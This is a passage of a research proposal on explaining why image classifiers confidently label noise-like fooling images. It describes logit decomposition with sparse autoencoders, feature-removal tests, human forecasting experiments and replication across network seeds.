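Researchers should also include a network when they already know how it recognises an object. Malhotra and colleagues' networks, which learned to recognise aeroplanes by a single pixel, would be ideal. If the analysis can't find that pixel, there is little reason to trust what it finds in ordinary static.

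The table shows which results would favour each account of fooling images. An image could fool a network for several reasons, so mixed results are likely.

| Step | Real cues | Interference | Confident regions alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split the logits | A few features that also matter in photographs of the object | Many weak, unrelated features, at least in earlier layers | Learned features summarise the score no better than random directions |
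| Remove features | Removing the shared features lowers the score for static and photographs | Removing weak features lowers the score for static much more than for photographs | The score falls gradually, whichever features go |
| Make new images | A description of the pattern is enough | Only a recipe that mixes many patterns works | No description works without the weights |
| Ask people to forecast | People improve, perhaps with amplified images | People improve only with a computer's help | People predict that a search will succeed, but not which label static will get |
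| Repeat on other networks | The same explanation works | It works where features overlap in similar ways | All the networks are easy to fool, but with different static |

**Splitting the logits.** Suppose a sparse autoencoder finds features with directions $v_i$ and activations $a_i$ in the last hidden layer, and leaves an error $e$ that it fails to capture. If $w_c$ and $w_r$ are the weights for the chosen label and the runner-up, the gap between their logits is

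$$z_c - z_r = \sum_i a_i\,(w_c - w_r)\cdot v_i + (w_c - w_r)\cdot e + (b_c - b_r)$$

where $b_c$ and $b_r$ are constants. Each term in the sum is one feature's contribution. It is better to split the gap than the "lion" logit alone, because a search can also succeed by lowering the other logits. The error term needs a line of its own in the results. If most of the gap comes from $e$, the autoencoder has missed whatever fools the network.

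This sum is exact at the last layer, but interference there can look like a strong feature, so the researchers would also have to trace the largest contributions back towards the pixels. Attribution graphs do this approximately, and *CLT-Forge* (2026) is a software library for building them. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) describes a simpler way to find candidate features, which is to rank them by how much more active they are in attacked images than in clean ones. Researchers could use the same method to compare static with photographs.

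Fooling images have an advantage over photographs in this analysis because a comparison image already exists. Żukowska and colleagues had to make one for each photograph by painting over the object. For static made by following the gradient, the starting noise is a perfect comparison, because it differs from the finished image only by what the search added. For SPOOF, the comparison is a black square.

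The researchers would next reset the most important features to their values for the starting image and measure how far the logit gap falls. For comparison, they would do the same with equally active features chosen at random. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) provides a way to make such changes in vision transformers.

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) suggests dividing the effect on the intended target by the average effect on everything else. A ratio near 1 means that removing the features was no more precise than general damage to the network. If removing ten features lowers the gap for "lion" by 8 but changes the other logits just as much, the experiment provides little evidence that those features are specific to "lion".

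One way to test an explanation is to see whether it helps someone make new fooling images. A person who has never had access to the network would receive only the written explanation and try to make the images by hand or with a short program, without running a search. Another person would receive the label and some examples instead. If the explanation is good, the first person's images should score clearly higher.

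The atlas patches worked about two times in five, but they were added to photographs of something similar to the intended class, such as a whale that the network had to classify as a shark. Starting from a blank picture is harder, so it isn't fair to expect the same success rate. Even a modest rise in the logit for the intended class would be informative if it were reliable.

An explanation could be tested by asking new volunteers to predict how the network labels new fooling images. For each image, they would choose between the network's label and three others it ranked highly. One group would have the explanation, another the same number of labelled examples, and another nothing. A fourth should get a convincing explanation written for the wrong features, because any explanation may make people look more carefully. People did poorly on static without help, so there is plenty of room to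 improve.

Every group should also be able to view an amplified copy of what the search added, in case the pattern is too faint to see. Ordinary online experiments would be enough for this step. Geirhos and colleagues note that people often struggle to understand feature visualisations, so the explanation should probably use words and examples as well as generated pictures.

**Repeating the test across networks.** The researchers would train several copies of the classifier from different random starting weights and test the same written explanation on each. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) cites work by Paulo and Belrose showing that autoencoders trained on the same data can learn different features, and addresses this problem. The researchers would therefore also have to train several autoencoders on each copy, because they could otherwise mistake a difference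 between two autoencoders for a difference between two networks. Circuits also vary. When Żukowska and colleagues looked for the same class's circuit with different photographs, the results shared only 60% to 80% of their combined connections.

Researchers could compare saved copies of a network from different stages of training to see when each cause appears. They should include the untrained network, because any fooling that already occurs there must come from the architecture and the random weights. If static becomes more effective later only because all the logits grow, dividing the logits by their typical size should remove the increase. If static becomes more effective just as a particular feature appears, that feature is a good candidate for the cause. If it becomes more effective as features overlap more, that would favour interference as the explanation, but it would only be a correlation.

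The computing time looks manageable. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that one attribution graph for a simple question about an image took 20 minutes on a single high-end graphics processor. At that rate, a thousand graphs would take about 14 days, and a classifier like GoogLeNet is much smaller than the model in that study. Writing good explanations and testing them on people would probably take longer.

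### If the explanation is a list of thousands

The study could work as planned and still produce a result that nobody can understand. The graphs in *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* contain up to 7,500 features for one question. A list that long for an image of static might be accurate and pass every test that involves removing features, but still not help a person predict anything.

Whether a shorter list would be enough depends on how unequally the features contribute. Suppose 1,000 features together produce the logit gap. If they all contribute equally, any ten account for 1% of it. If the second-largest contributes half as much as the largest, the third-largest a third as much, and so on, the top ten account for 39% and the top 100 for 69%. Nobody has measured this distribution for a fooling image, and the measurement would be one of the most useful results of the study.

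Negative contributions make the problem worse, because a summary can then include nearly all the contributions and still get the total badly wrong. If positive contributions add up to 60 and negative ones to −48, the gap is again 12. A summary that includes all of the negative contributions and 90% of the positive ones gives a gap of 6, half the true value.

A short summary could still be faithful if it describes groups of features rather than single ones. For example, 700 of the 1,000 equal contributions might come from features that respond to coarse, fur-like textures. The summary "The static contains a faint fur-like texture" would then account for 8.4 of the 12 points. The researchers could test it by removing all 700 features together, and a volunteer could use it to judge new images.

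Such groups are easy to invent after the fact. Szegedy and colleagues found that random mixtures of units seemed as meaningful as real ones. To test whether the names explain anything, the researchers should mix in randomly chosen groups, ask people to name all the groups without knowing which are real, and check whether the names of the real groups lead to better forecasts than the names of the random ones.

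Whether people can understand the reason will probably depend on the kind of image. A CPPN pattern with red stitching may need only a few features, so a sentence might explain most of its score. For static made by following the gradient, the search can use any feature that raises the score, however slightly, whether or not the features belong together. The shortest faithful explanation might then describe the search and the network's weights without mentioning anything in the picture.
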